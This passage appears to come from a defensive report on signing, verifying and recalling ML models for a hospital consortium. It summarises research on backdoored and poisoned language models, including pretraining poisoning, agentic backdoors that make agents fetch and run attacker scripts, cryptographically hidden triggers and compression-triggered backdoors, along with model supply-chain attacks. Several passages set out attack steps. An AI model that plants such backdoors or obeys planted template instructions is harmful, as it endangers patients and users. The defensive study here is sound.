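Neither an attestation report nor a proof covers what the office does after the final round, so it could run every round correctly and then put different weights into release 8. The hospitals can check for this because they each receive the final shared model. They can hash its weights and compare the result with the hash in the signed manifest, as long as the office publishes the weights in the same file format. If the office converts the weights first, it must also publish the conversion program so that hospitals can repeat the conversion before comparing hashes.

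## What if the model was poisoned before it was signed?

A signature preserves whatever the office signed. If release 7 already contains a backdoor when the office signs it, every scanner receives the backdoor intact, along with proof that the release came from the office. The signature also hinders repair, because if a hospital edits the weights to remove the backdoor, the edited file will fail the check.

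Hospital 13 planted its backdoor through client updates. An attacker could also poison the public data or the pre-trained model that a project starts from, or take over the program that builds the release.

### 250 documents

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of that text, such as 0.1%, an unrealistic amount for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. The larger models trained on far more clean text.

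Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, a fixed string of characters, and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens (words or parts of words). The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger.

To measure the effect, Souly and colleagues had the models continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. An increase of 50 means the text has noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size tested, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 420,000 of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

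The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. Souly and colleagues taught a model to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones.

Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, though, and users would notice it. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that a model's sensitivity to poison also changes during training, so 250 poisoned documents is not a universal threshold.

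### Backdoors that run commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous backdoor and followed it through every later stage of training. Their models became agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. When the trigger appeared in the backdoored agent's input, the agent issued a command to download a script from the attacker's web address and run it. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, so the harm can change long after the model is signed, without changing the model's hash.

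The most effective poisoned documents were ordinary-looking technical texts, such as a note about a software change, rather than examples of an agent misbehaving. They mentioned that a certain kind of folder required this command. The trigger was any folder path containing "anthropic", which would occur naturally on that company's computers.

Hu and colleagues poisoned only the first of the four training stages. They gave the finished agents 32 tries at each test request and counted an attack as successful if the command appeared at least once. The success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model (0.6 billion weights), 51.9% for the middle one (1.7 billion) and 92.7% for the largest (4 billion). When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker had to insert into text the agent would read, the rate for the largest model was 10.5%.

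This attack needed far more poisoned documents than the gibberish one. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the training text, about half a million documents. With 2,500 documents, the rare-string backdoor still worked on 1.4% of requests, but they trained only one model that way.

Other kinds of poison fade more easily with clean training. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used posts on public discussion pages to make models favour one name over another. After fine-tuning on clean data, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, and models roughly 10 to 20 times larger kept less than 15%. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, larger models were more vulnerable. Perhaps clean training can correct a general preference because it covers similar questions, but rarely affects a rule about one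 particular trigger.

The consortium trains its classifier on its own scans, so poisoned web pages are not a direct threat. But if it built a report-writing assistant on a downloaded language model, it would inherit any poisoning in that model and would also need to check the data it added. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that poisoned datasets and poisoned saved models can make coding agents run an attacker's commands.

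### What tests before approval can find

Before signing a release, the office tests it on scans with known answers. This detects a model that has become worse overall, but a good backdoor doesn't reduce ordinary performance. On five standard tests, Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5%, and the clean model averaged 58.3%. The poisoned agents issued the attacker's command in 0.0% of their answers to ordinary requests, and in at most 0.06% of their answers to requests that resembled the attack but lacked the trigger.

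The office could find hospital 13's backdoor by luck if a test scan happened to contain the metal marker. Suppose one scan in 100,000 does, and the office tests 10,000 scans. The probability that at least one contains the marker is:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

Even then, the office might not notice one more mistake, because a model that is right 94% of the time already makes 600 mistakes on 10,000 scans.

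Testers can also try to guess the trigger, but a close guess may not activate the backdoor. Strings that only resembled the trigger mostly failed to set off Souly and colleagues' backdoors. The folder trigger was less specific and worked about as well on paths absent from the poisoned documents (92.0%) as on paths in them (92.2%). Testing that agent with realistic folder names from the targeted company would have had a good chance of exposing the backdoor.

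The choice of test computer matters too. Computers round numbers after each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. If a computer keeps three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because it rounds 100.4 down twice, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Different chips add numbers in different orders, and the differences in their results are normally harmless.

*FloatDoor* (Eisenbarth, 2026) shows how an attacker can amplify them until a language model misbehaves on only one type of hardware. In one demonstration, the model wrote exploitable code only on the chosen platform. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) describes a model that was harmless on an NVIDIA graphics processor but ran a command on an Apple computer. The weights were identical on both machines, so the hash was too. The office should therefore test each release on the same kinds of scanner that will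 run it, as well as in its data centre.

Specialised detectors check a model for signs of a backdoor before the trigger appears. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage detection method for models modified with LoRA, a technique that adds a small set of new weights to an existing model. These detectors may catch many real attacks, but cryptographers have proved that no practical detector can catch every backdoor in some kinds of model.

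### A signature check hidden inside the model

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to sell customers a secret way to get any loan approved, and it can build such a backdoor from a digital signature scheme.

To attack the consortium's scan classifier this way, the attacker would generate a private and a public key and add a second part to the model, which would run alongside the classifier and contain the public key. The added part would treat some of each scan as a message and the lowest bits of some other pixels as a possible signature. It would reverse the classifier's answer if the signature was valid and leave it unchanged otherwise.

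To make a scan with a tumour come out as "clear", the attacker signs the message part of the scan with the private key and writes the signature into the lowest bits. A common type of signature has 512 bits, so it fits into 512 pixels. About half of these bits will already have the right value, so the attacker changes only roughly 256 of the image's 262,144 pixels, each by one step of brightness, which no doctor would see.

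An ordinary scan has practically no chance of containing a valid signature. To find a scan on which the backdoored model and the original disagree, a tester would have to forge a signature, which is infeasible. The property that stops an attacker from signing a fake release 8 therefore also stops the office from finding the backdoor by testing. Seeing scans that the attacker has already altered doesn't help either, because each new scan needs a new signature. By contrast, anyone who spots hospital 13's metal marker can reuse it.

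This backdoor is undetectable to someone who can only feed the model inputs and observe its outputs (black-box access). Someone who can read the weights (white-box access) might notice the signature check, because this construction isn't designed to hide it.

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a backdoor that withstands inspection of the weights. It works on a type of network with one hidden layer whose weights are random numbers that training doesn't change. The attacker runs the agreed training program on the agreed data, but replaces these weights with others that contain a secret pattern. Telling the two sets of weights apart would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. To reverse an answer, the attacker adds the secret pattern to the input.

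This proof does not cover the consortium's model, because modern image classifiers have many layers and training changes nearly all their weights. The backdoor key may also be less useful than it seems. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), someone without the key can manipulate one of these white-box models even more effectively than the key's owner can.

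Their own construction works for networks with many layers, and even a detector with unlimited computing power could barely tell the backdoored models from clean ones. The key's owner can heavily alter any input while keeping the model's output almost the same. The network's first layer must still consist of fixed random numbers, and the remaining layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much.

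Other recent work drops some of these restrictions. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis and colleagues, 2024) also covers language models, but relies on a method of disguising programs that is still far too slow to use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) deal with pre-trained image classifiers, which makes them the most relevant to the consortium.

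All of these attackers control the finished model or its training, so the results apply more directly to a dishonest server operator or build engineer than to one hospital among 20. Further training does not reliably help either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can modify any network so that it gives the same answers but cannot be changed by the usual kinds of further training. In a federated system, this modification would be detectable because every hospital would return an update of zero.

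The office could add a little random noise to every scan before the model reads it, which would scramble a signature hidden in the lowest bits. But an attacker who expected this could encode the signature so that it survives the noise. Too much noise would also make the model less accurate on unaltered scans.

### Malicious software with valid provenance

An attacker who takes over the build process, as in the SolarWinds breach, does not need to poison any data. Pearcy (2025), in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*, writes that the attackers' code went undetected for months, partly because it had a valid signature. He recommends scanning models for malicious content as well as signing them. His argument is sound, although his employer, HiddenLayer, sells a scanner.

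In December 2024, attackers corrupted the automated build of Ultralytics, a popular Python package for image-recognition models. They inserted a cryptocurrency miner during the build without changing the reviewed source code. The project's own release process then published the compromised package.

An insider, such as the ByteDance intern whom Gan and Ghodsi mention, may not have to break into anything.

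Such attacks became more common in 2026, and several produced malicious packages with valid provenance, the signed record of where and how a package was built. On 11 May, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of tools for building websites. One of the packages was downloaded more than 12.7 million times a week. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* calls the attack the first documented case of its kind on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript software. Centraleyes' *The TanStack Breach and the Fragility of Trusted Code* reports that the attackers got their code to run on the machine that built TanStack's releases, and the official process published all the malicious versions within six minutes. The provenance was accurate because TanStack's own system had built the packages.

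GitHub, which owns npm, responded by changing npm and its own build service, as Ose and Steindler (2026) described in July in *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*. More cases followed. In August, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten malicious versions of another package, all with valid provenance. In September, Mascellino (2026) covered one more case in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*.

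A different flaw affected npm's "trusted publishing", which accepts packages from a named build process instead of a person with a password. If a developer had abandoned the GitHub name that npm trusted, anyone could claim it and publish in the developer's place. According to Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, more than 1,500 packages were vulnerable. GitHub says it has released fixes.

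None of these cases involved a signed AI model, but with keyless signing, scanners rely on a build process in the same way. If the office's build program signs release 8 automatically, an attacker who runs code inside that program can obtain a genuine signature without stealing a key. TUF's separate offline approval keys reduce this risk, but the people who hold them also need evidence that the build is clean. They could get it by having two independent build systems produce the release from the same trained weights and comparing the hashes.

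### A publisher who changed the model later

Sometimes the publisher is the attacker. On 26 November 2026, the security researcher Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model collections on Hugging Face and found five malicious language models with a total of 2,428 downloads. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) attributes them to two publishers. Its title overstates the number of victims, because Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and not everyone who downloads a model runs it.

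The models used GGUF, a format that stores the weights in the same file as the chat template, the script that lays out each conversation. Programs that load a GGUF file read only the parts listed in its table of contents, so an attacker can append other data without affecting the model.

A publisher called Mir2k uploaded two model files, each with a program for remotely controlling Windows computers hidden at the end. At first, nothing activated the program. On 26 November, Mir2k replaced the models' templates with versions containing an instruction to begin every answer with a command. A user who copied and ran the command would extract the hidden program from the model file and start it.

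The other publisher, timdedid, used the template and needed no hidden program. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) explains that when a user typed "What is", the template inserted a fake instruction telling coding agents to download and run a script.

If Mir2k had signed both versions, both signatures would have been valid. A user who accepted only files matching the first version's hash would have refused the new template, but would still have had the malware on disk. A user who accepted any file signed by Mir2k would have installed the new version too.

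A program that inspects the file can detect this attack, unlike a backdoor in the weights. Düzgün's scanner checks the template and looks for data after the end of the model, without running anything. It can also rebuild a clean file with the same weights. The office could run such a check before signing, or choose a format such as safetensors, whose loader rejects files with extra data at the end.

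### Signing the whole pipeline

Supporters of signing could reply that the office should sign records of the data, the training and the build as well as the finished model. An attacker would then have fewer places to interfere unnoticed.

The records could start with the training data. If each hospital combined the hashes of its labelled scans in a tree and signed the root, the office could use an inclusion proof to settle a dispute over whether the hospital had used a certain scan. As with any signed dataset, the signature would not reveal labels falsified before signing.

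For the build, the office could follow SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework that grades how well a project can prove where its software came from. At level 1, the project provides a record of how it built the software. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs that record. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key inaccessible to the build steps. A scanner that required a record signed by the build service could reject a release that an engineer had built on a laptop. It would still accept a release like TanStack's, whose malicious packages came with valid SLSA records.

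Attested training would let the hospitals confirm which program trained the model. However, Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box backdoor works even when the attacker proves that the agreed program ran on the agreed data, because the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The hospitals could choose these numbers together. Each would pick a secret number and publish its hash. Once all 20 hashes were public, the hospitals would reveal their numbers and combine them into one starting value for the random-number generator. As long as at least one hospital chose honestly and none dropped out after seeing the others' numbers, no one could control the result.

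*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes joining records like these into a chain. The records cover, in order, the training data, the weights, optionally a compressed version of the model, the model's installation on a particular system, and its individual answers. Each record after the first contains the hash of the one before it, so an auditor can trace an answer back to the training data.

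The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It is not a standard, and its text allows others to cite it only as "work in progress". The first version expired on 2 October 2026, but Liu and Tsai cite a second version from August.

Sharif names the 250-document finding as one reason for the proposal, but the record for training data states only how the developer screened for poison and how many documents the screening flagged. The draft's example shows zero flagged documents in a set of 15 million, and the record would be the same if the screening had missed 250 poisoned ones.

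| Addition | What it makes harder | What the hospitals still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Signed hashes of the data | Changing the data after signing | Whoever collected and labelled the data |
| SLSA build records | Releasing a model built outside the official system | The build system and everything that went into it |
| Attested training | Running a different training program | The chip, the data and the source of random numbers |
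| Sharif's chain of records | Swapping a model or dataset between stages | The signer at each stage and the root key, whose thief could forge the whole chain |

An attacker facing all of these checks would have to act before the first signature or corrupt a signer, which rules out many outsiders but not the person at hospital 13.

### After a backdoor is found

Signed records are more useful against poisoning after someone has discovered it. Suppose a radiologist at hospital 6 notices that release 7 labelled a scan with an obvious tumour "clear", and that the scan has a metal marker in one corner.

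The office first hashes the model on that scanner. If the hash does not match the manifest, someone has probably tampered with that copy. If it matches, every scanner with release 7 has the same problem, and the office can study the backdoor on its own copy.

Next, the office needs to know which scanners to fix. It can check an inventory like that of Uptane's Director, which lists what each device last reported, since a signature does not record where a release went. The office then withdraws release 7, sends out a replacement and contacts the clinics whose scanners are offline.

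The hospitals then have to find the patients whose scans need to be checked again. In Sharif's proposal, every signed answer includes the hash of the weights that produced it, so a hospital could list all the scans that release 7 had analysed. An ordinary log with the release number would also work, as long as nobody had edited it.

To find the source, the office tests its archived releases with the marker. If release 6 is clean, the backdoor was introduced between that release and the poisoned one. If the office has kept the signed client updates, it can rebuild the shared model after each round and look for the first version that reacts to the marker. It can then repeat that round's averaging 20 times, leaving out a different hospital each time. Secure aggregation would make this impossible. A slow attack over many rounds would also be harder to trace than a single large update.

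Other organisations may have built their own models on release 7, and the office may not know about them. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites research finding that developers often leave dependencies between models implicit and track them poorly. *Providing Assurance and Scrutability on Shared Data and Machine Learning Models* (2021) suggests using a bill of materials, a list of everything that went into a model, to trace the effects of a faulty data source. If these lists were signed, a developer could search a product's list for the hash of release 7.

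Recall is much harder on a public hub. Düzgün could publish file hashes and other signs of infection, but had no list of the people who made the 2,428 downloads. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November has the hidden program but not the template that activates it, and may never notice anything wrong.

Signed records can also help establish who was responsible. In the Ultralytics case, the first two malicious versions had signed build records and two later ones did not. This pointed investigators to a corrupted build for the first pair and a stolen upload token for the second. If the office traces the backdoor to an update with hospital 13's signature, the hospital cannot plausibly claim that the office invented the update. But the signature does not identify the person who relabelled the scans, or rule out that someone broke into the hospital's computer. The consortium can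 at least question the hospital's staff and suspend its membership, whereas a signature from Mir2k might lead only to an abandoned account.

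## Does the original signature cover a compressed or fine-tuned copy?

The original signature does not cover a compressed or fine-tuned copy, because it covers only the exact bytes that the office signed. Many devices run a different file. Suppose the scanners in some small clinics have too little memory for release 8, so their manufacturer compresses the model, which changes the weights file and its hash. The office's signature is still valid for the original release, but it doesn't match the file in the clinics, even if the manufacturer did everything right.

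### Compression, fine-tuning and adapters

The usual way to compress a model is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the compression program divides the weights into small blocks, picks a scale s for each block, and stores each weight w as a whole number of steps:

w ≈ s × round(w / s)

With a scale of 0.1, the program stores a weight of 0.52 as 5 steps, and the device reads it as 0.50. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks the file to slightly more than a quarter of its original size, because the file also holds the scales.

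Fine-tuning can change every weight. According to Google, a separate team typically does it after another has trained the large general model.

An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small file of extra ones. In the common LoRA method, a layer with a table of weights W uses W + BA, where B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B might have 16 columns and A 16 rows, for a total of 131,072 numbers compared with 16.8 million in W. The signature on the original file remains valid, but it does not cover the combination of the original weights and the adapter.

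CoSAI therefore wants whoever derives a model from another one to sign the result as a new model.

### What the compressor's signature proves

If the manufacturer signs its compressed copy, the signature shows that the file came from the manufacturer, but not that it started from release 8 or compressed that release honestly.

A dishonest employee could tamper with the model inconspicuously. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) describes an attack that plants a backdoor just by choosing which weights to round up and which to round down. On VGG-16, an older image classifier, the backdoor worked every time and reduced accuracy by 0.8%.

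A publisher can avoid this problem by making the compressed copies itself. IBM's *gguf* describes an automated process that converts, tests and publishes the company's Granite models in GGUF, the single-file format that the malware on Hugging Face used. Usually, though, someone other than the publisher makes the compressed copies.

Users who don't trust that person could repeat the compression and compare hashes, as the hospitals can with a reproducible build of the averaging program. This check works well for ordinary programs. In continuous tests, the Linux distribution Debian rebuilds more than 96% of its packages from source with identical bytes.

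### 198 popular models

Liu and Tsai examined whether outsiders could do the same for compressed models. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF collections on Hugging Face, most of them language models. Two contained no GGUF weights, leaving 198 from 61 publishers.

For each one, they checked whether an outsider could get the original weights, the calibration file if there was one, and a record of the program version and computer setup used. A calibration file contains statistics about which weights matter most, computed by running the model on sample text. The compression program uses these statistics to round the important weights more carefully.

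None of the 198 collections met all these requirements. Of these, 148 lacked only the record of the version and setup, for which GGUF has no standard field. Nineteen of the written descriptions gave the version of llama.cpp, the open-source program that made the files, but none named the compiler or processor type.

Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files, a 4-bit and an 8-bit version of each of four models. With only the descriptions, they reproduced one. They then supplied two missing settings.

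The first was the recipe, which gives the format of each part of the model. The publisher had labelled the files as 4-bit or 8-bit but stored some parts at higher precision. Liu and Tsai could read the recipe from the compressed files. The second was a compiler setting called floating-point contraction.

With both settings, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of the eight files bit for bit on an x86 processor, the type made by Intel and AMD, and five on an Apple processor. The Apple copies of the other two stored blocks of zeros differently, which has no effect on the model. The eighth file came from an older version of llama.cpp that is compiled differently depending on the computer's processor. They tried six setups without reproducing it.

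All four models came from one publisher, who discloses more than most, so the result of seven out of eight is not an estimate for the other collections. It does show that small, easily recorded details can prevent verification.

The calibration file is harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same model and the same text, and none of its 186 sets of values exactly matched the published ones. The typical difference was only about 0.006%, but compressing the model with the new file instead of the published one changed 141 of the compressed model's 335 parts, so publishers have to provide the calibration file itself.

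### One rounding or two

Contraction affects how often a computer rounds. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and calculates 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. The exact product is 1.0201. If the computer rounds it to 1.02 before subtracting, the answer is 0. Many processors can multiply and add in one operation and round only at the end, which gives 0.0001. The compiler decides which method a program uses.

llama.cpp tries several scales for each block and keeps the one with the smallest rounding error. If two scales are almost equally good, a difference as small as 0.0001 can determine which one it keeps, and a different scale can change the stored numbers throughout the block.

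Liu and Tsai compressed one model in four formats on both an Apple computer and an x86 computer. With the default settings, three of the four files differed between the machines. After they switched contraction off, all four matched. The compressed model then scored 0.06% worse on a standard measure, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A proposal to switch contraction off by default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

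Developers can strip out the dates that build tools insert into ordinary programs. In model files, the differences are in the weights themselves, so developers can only remove the cause of the differences or record the setup that produced them.

### A manifest for the compression step

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever compresses a model should sign a manifest of everything that went into it:

- the hash of the source weights
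- the recipe for each part of the model
- the exact calibration file
- the program version, compiler settings and processor type
- the tokenizer, chat template and other parts that are not weights

Independent parties would repeat the compression and publish signed results in a transparency log. A clinic could look up these results without compressing anything itself. If the settings guarantee a single correct output, one honest party is enough to expose a false copy.

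Sharif's proposed chain of records includes one for compression, which contains the hashes of the source, the result and the compression program, along with the size of the rounding errors in each layer. But this record does not require the calibration file, and someone with a different type of computer cannot work out from the program's hash how to build an equivalent program.

Some compression methods run on GPUs and may never give identical results on different machines. For these, Liu and Tsai suggest running the compression in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which could attest that an approved program processed the stated inputs.

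### Checking a sample of the blocks

Repeating the whole compression takes time, so a verifier might prefer to check some randomly chosen blocks. If a model has N blocks, an attacker has altered m of them and the verifier checks k, the probability of finding at least one altered block is:

P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. Suppose 10 of 10,000 blocks are altered and the verifier checks 2,600 at random. Each altered block has a 74% chance of being missed. The chance of missing all ten is about 0.74¹⁰, or 5%, so the verifier has about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

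About 300 checks would give the same confidence if 100 blocks were altered, but the verifier would need 9,500 if only one were. Sampling is therefore least useful against an attacker who alters only a few blocks.

A language model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks. Liu and Tsai calculate that if 100 of them were altered, a verifier would have to check 810,000 blocks to be 95% confident of finding at least one. That sample is only 3% of the model, but the proofs that its blocks belong to the signed file could take up about 0.65 GB. The verifier also needs the matching source weights. If the publisher signed one ordinary hash of the source file, checking any part of it means downloading all 14 GB. Liu and Tsai therefore prefer to repeat the whole compression whenever possible.

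### Tampering that looks like an honest difference

If nobody recorded the compressor's settings, even a copy made honestly may differ from the verifier's own. The verifier then has to judge whether the differences come from tampering.

Liu and Tsai found that changing only the contraction setting altered 0.22% of the weights in a model with 1.5 billion weights, mostly by very small amounts. An attacker who changes stored numbers at random usually moves the weights further, so a statistical test can detect the tampering if enough numbers are changed. But a verifier who had to allow for all the setups in the study could miss about two million random changes.

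A targeted attack needs far fewer changes. Liu and Tsai altered only the weights that represent one word, and made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". Each change was too small for their statistical tests to detect. The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried. An attacker can also stay within Sharif's limits on rounding errors. An exact comparison of hashes would reveal even a single changed weight.

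### Weights built to misbehave once compressed

Repeating the compression cannot protect against an attack already built into the source weights. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) built models that behave well until they are compressed to GGUF, even by someone acting honestly.

The attack uses the fact that many different weights round to the same value. With a scale of 0.1, everything between 0.45 and 0.55 becomes 0.5. An attacker can therefore change the full-precision model without changing its compressed version:

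1. Train a malicious model.

2. For each weight, estimate a range in which it will probably still round to the same value. In GGUF the scales depend on many weights at once, so the attacker keeps the weights that determine them fixed.

3. Train the malicious behaviour out of the full-precision model, but keep every weight within its range.

The attacker publishes the resulting model, and anyone who compresses it restores the malicious behaviour. The table gives results for Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion weights, in a popular 4-bit format.

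| | Original model | Attacked model, full precision | Attacked model, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code without detected security flaws | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |

At full precision, the attacked model in the first row wrote safer code than the original, which would make it attractive to download. The attacker also doesn't need to know which format users will choose, because the attack worked in nine formats with the same weights. Liu and Tsai briefly tried the published attack code on a smaller model with 0.5 billion weights and did not get a working attack.

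Sharif cites this kind of attack as a reason for the compression record, but the record would not expose it, because the source hash would be correct, the compression would have been done as recorded, and the rounding errors would be no larger than usual.

Image classifiers are vulnerable too. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) repeats an earlier attack in which the trigger is a white square in the corner of the picture, much like hospital 13's metal marker. After the classifier was compressed to 8 bits, the trigger worked more than 90% of the time.

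Inspecting the source weights is unlikely to reveal such an attack. *AGENTQ* (2026) finds that several statistics of the weights agree to three or four significant figures between attacked and clean models. The office has to test the compressed model's behaviour instead. According to *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026), the attack depends on people testing the model at full precision and compressing it later on their own hardware. The consortium can prevent this by having the office compress, test and sign every version that scanners will run. Such tests should catch a model that writes unsafe code in general, but they could still miss a backdoor that needs both compression and a secret marker.

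Egashira and colleagues also tested a defence that adds a little random noise to the weights before compression, so that many no longer round as the attacker planned. The right amount of noise restored the models' original code security, but that amount was ten times larger for one model than for another, and too much noise made the models worse. If the office used this defence, it would have to record the noise in the manifest so that others could still reproduce the file.

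### Adapters that pass their tests

An attacker can achieve something similar with an adapter alone, without changing the model itself. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained adapters that respond to the rounding errors in a compressed model (*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*).

One of these adapters was meant to help a language model block unsafe requests. With the uncompressed model, it wrongly approved 7.3% of requests from a forbidden category, the same rate as a benign adapter. After compression, it approved between 48% and 94%, depending on which of five methods the user chose. The attack could also work with 4-bit compression tools that Li and colleagues had not used in training, though less reliably.

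Every signature could be valid in this attack. The model comes from a trusted publisher, the adapter is the file its author signed, and the compression has not been tampered with. The harmful behaviour appears only when the three are combined.

Li and colleagues recommend testing the adapter on the same cases with both the uncompressed and the compressed model. For each category, the tester counts the cases that were right before compression and wrong afterwards. Suppose the office tests 200 scans with tumours, and compression turns 12 correct answers into wrong ones. That is 6% of the scans, so the office would reject the combination if its limit was 2%. Improvements on other scans don't offset the new errors. The office would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the compression settings.

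### Can an outsider recompute the average?

An auditor can also check the server's averaging by repeating the calculation and comparing hashes. To check round 41, the auditor would need the shared model from before the round, all 20 signed client updates, the weight given to each hospital and the averaging program. Hashes on a ledger are not enough, so somebody has to store the full updates.

To protect patients' privacy, the auditor could add up the masked updates from secure aggregation instead. If a hospital drops out during the round, its masks no longer cancel, so the auditor also needs the values the server used to remove them.

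Even with all the right inputs, the auditor may get a different hash, because rounding can vary with the order of addition and between chips. If the server adds client updates in the order they arrive, two correct calculations can differ in the last digits. Doctors would never notice a difference that small, but it would still change the hash.

The auditor could accept tiny differences, but compression can magnify them. With a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.4499999 rounds to 0.4 and one of 0.4500001 rounds to 0.5, so two almost identical models could produce different compressed files.

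The consortium could instead fix the program, its settings and the order of addition, for example by hospital number. Adding whole numbers is more robust. If each hospital multiplies its update by 1,000,000 and rounds it before signing, updates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 become 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000. Their sum is 600,000 in any order on any computer. The office then only has to specify how to convert the sum back into weights. Secure aggregation normally uses whole numbers anyway.

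If the hashes match, the office averaged the updates correctly, including any poisoned ones.

### Signing local versions as a chain

Suppose a children's hospital trains an adapter for the compressed copy of release 8. Four signed statements could link the model running on its scanners to the original release.

| Signer | What the statement covers | What it refers back to |
|---|---|---|
| Office | The files of release 8 | Nothing |
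| Manufacturer | The compressed copy, with its recipe and settings | The hash of release 8 |
| Children's hospital | The adapter | The hash of the compressed copy |
| Office | Test results and approval for this combination | The hashes of the compressed copy and the adapter |

A scanner would check that each signature comes from the signer expected for that step, and then that the hashes link each step to the next. Without the office's final approval, an attacker could combine a genuine adapter and a genuine model that nobody had tested together. Spoczynski and Melara also argue that systems should verify both the base model and the adapter and preserve the cryptographic link between them.

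It is best to keep these statements separate from the signatures on the files. The office can then add a new test result without invalidating anything. If the office withdraws release 8, it can also search the statements for every copy descended from that release.

An outsider who has the source files and settings can check the compression by repeating it. Checking the adapter's training the same way would require the children's scans, so in practice an outsider has to trust the hospital or rely on attested training.

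If the manufacturer's statement does not identify the model it compressed, there is no unbroken record linking the compressed copy to release 8. CoSAI expects such gaps and wants systems to fall back on partial checks. The office could instead compress release 8 itself and use that copy in place of the manufacturer's.

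## Will today's signatures stay secure as code-breaking advances?

Every check described so far assumes that nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key. Someone who breaks a signature scheme can forge signatures using only the public key, which anyone can read. They could sign a malicious "release 9", and every scanner would accept it.

If an attacker broke the signature scheme, many of the protections against stolen keys would fail together. The 2-of-3 threshold would not help, because the attacker could forge signatures for all three keys without stealing any of them. The attacker could also forge any TUF metadata, log checkpoints and attestation reports signed with the same scheme. Hashes would still work, so a hospital that had recorded the hash of release 8 could still recognise the genuine file.

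### Forged releases and recorded secrets

An attacker can record encrypted client updates today and read them years later, once the encryption is broken. Signatures do not carry this risk, because a signature forged in 2032 cannot make a scanner install anything in 2026. The office can therefore use a signature scheme safely until somebody breaks it, provided that scanners have stopped accepting it by then.

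A device with a permanently stored public key cannot stop accepting signatures that the key verifies. Suppose a manufacturer puts the key in a scanner's read-only memory, and a clinic uses the scanner from 2026 to 2038. If somebody breaks the signature scheme in 2032, the scanner will accept forged releases for its last six years.

A replaceable key helps only if the office replaces it before attackers can break it. Scanners accept new root keys because the old ones have signed for them, and an attacker who breaks the old keys can forge those signatures too. A scanner that was offline during the switch still trusts the old keys when it reconnects, so a technician may have to visit it.

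### What was known in December 2026

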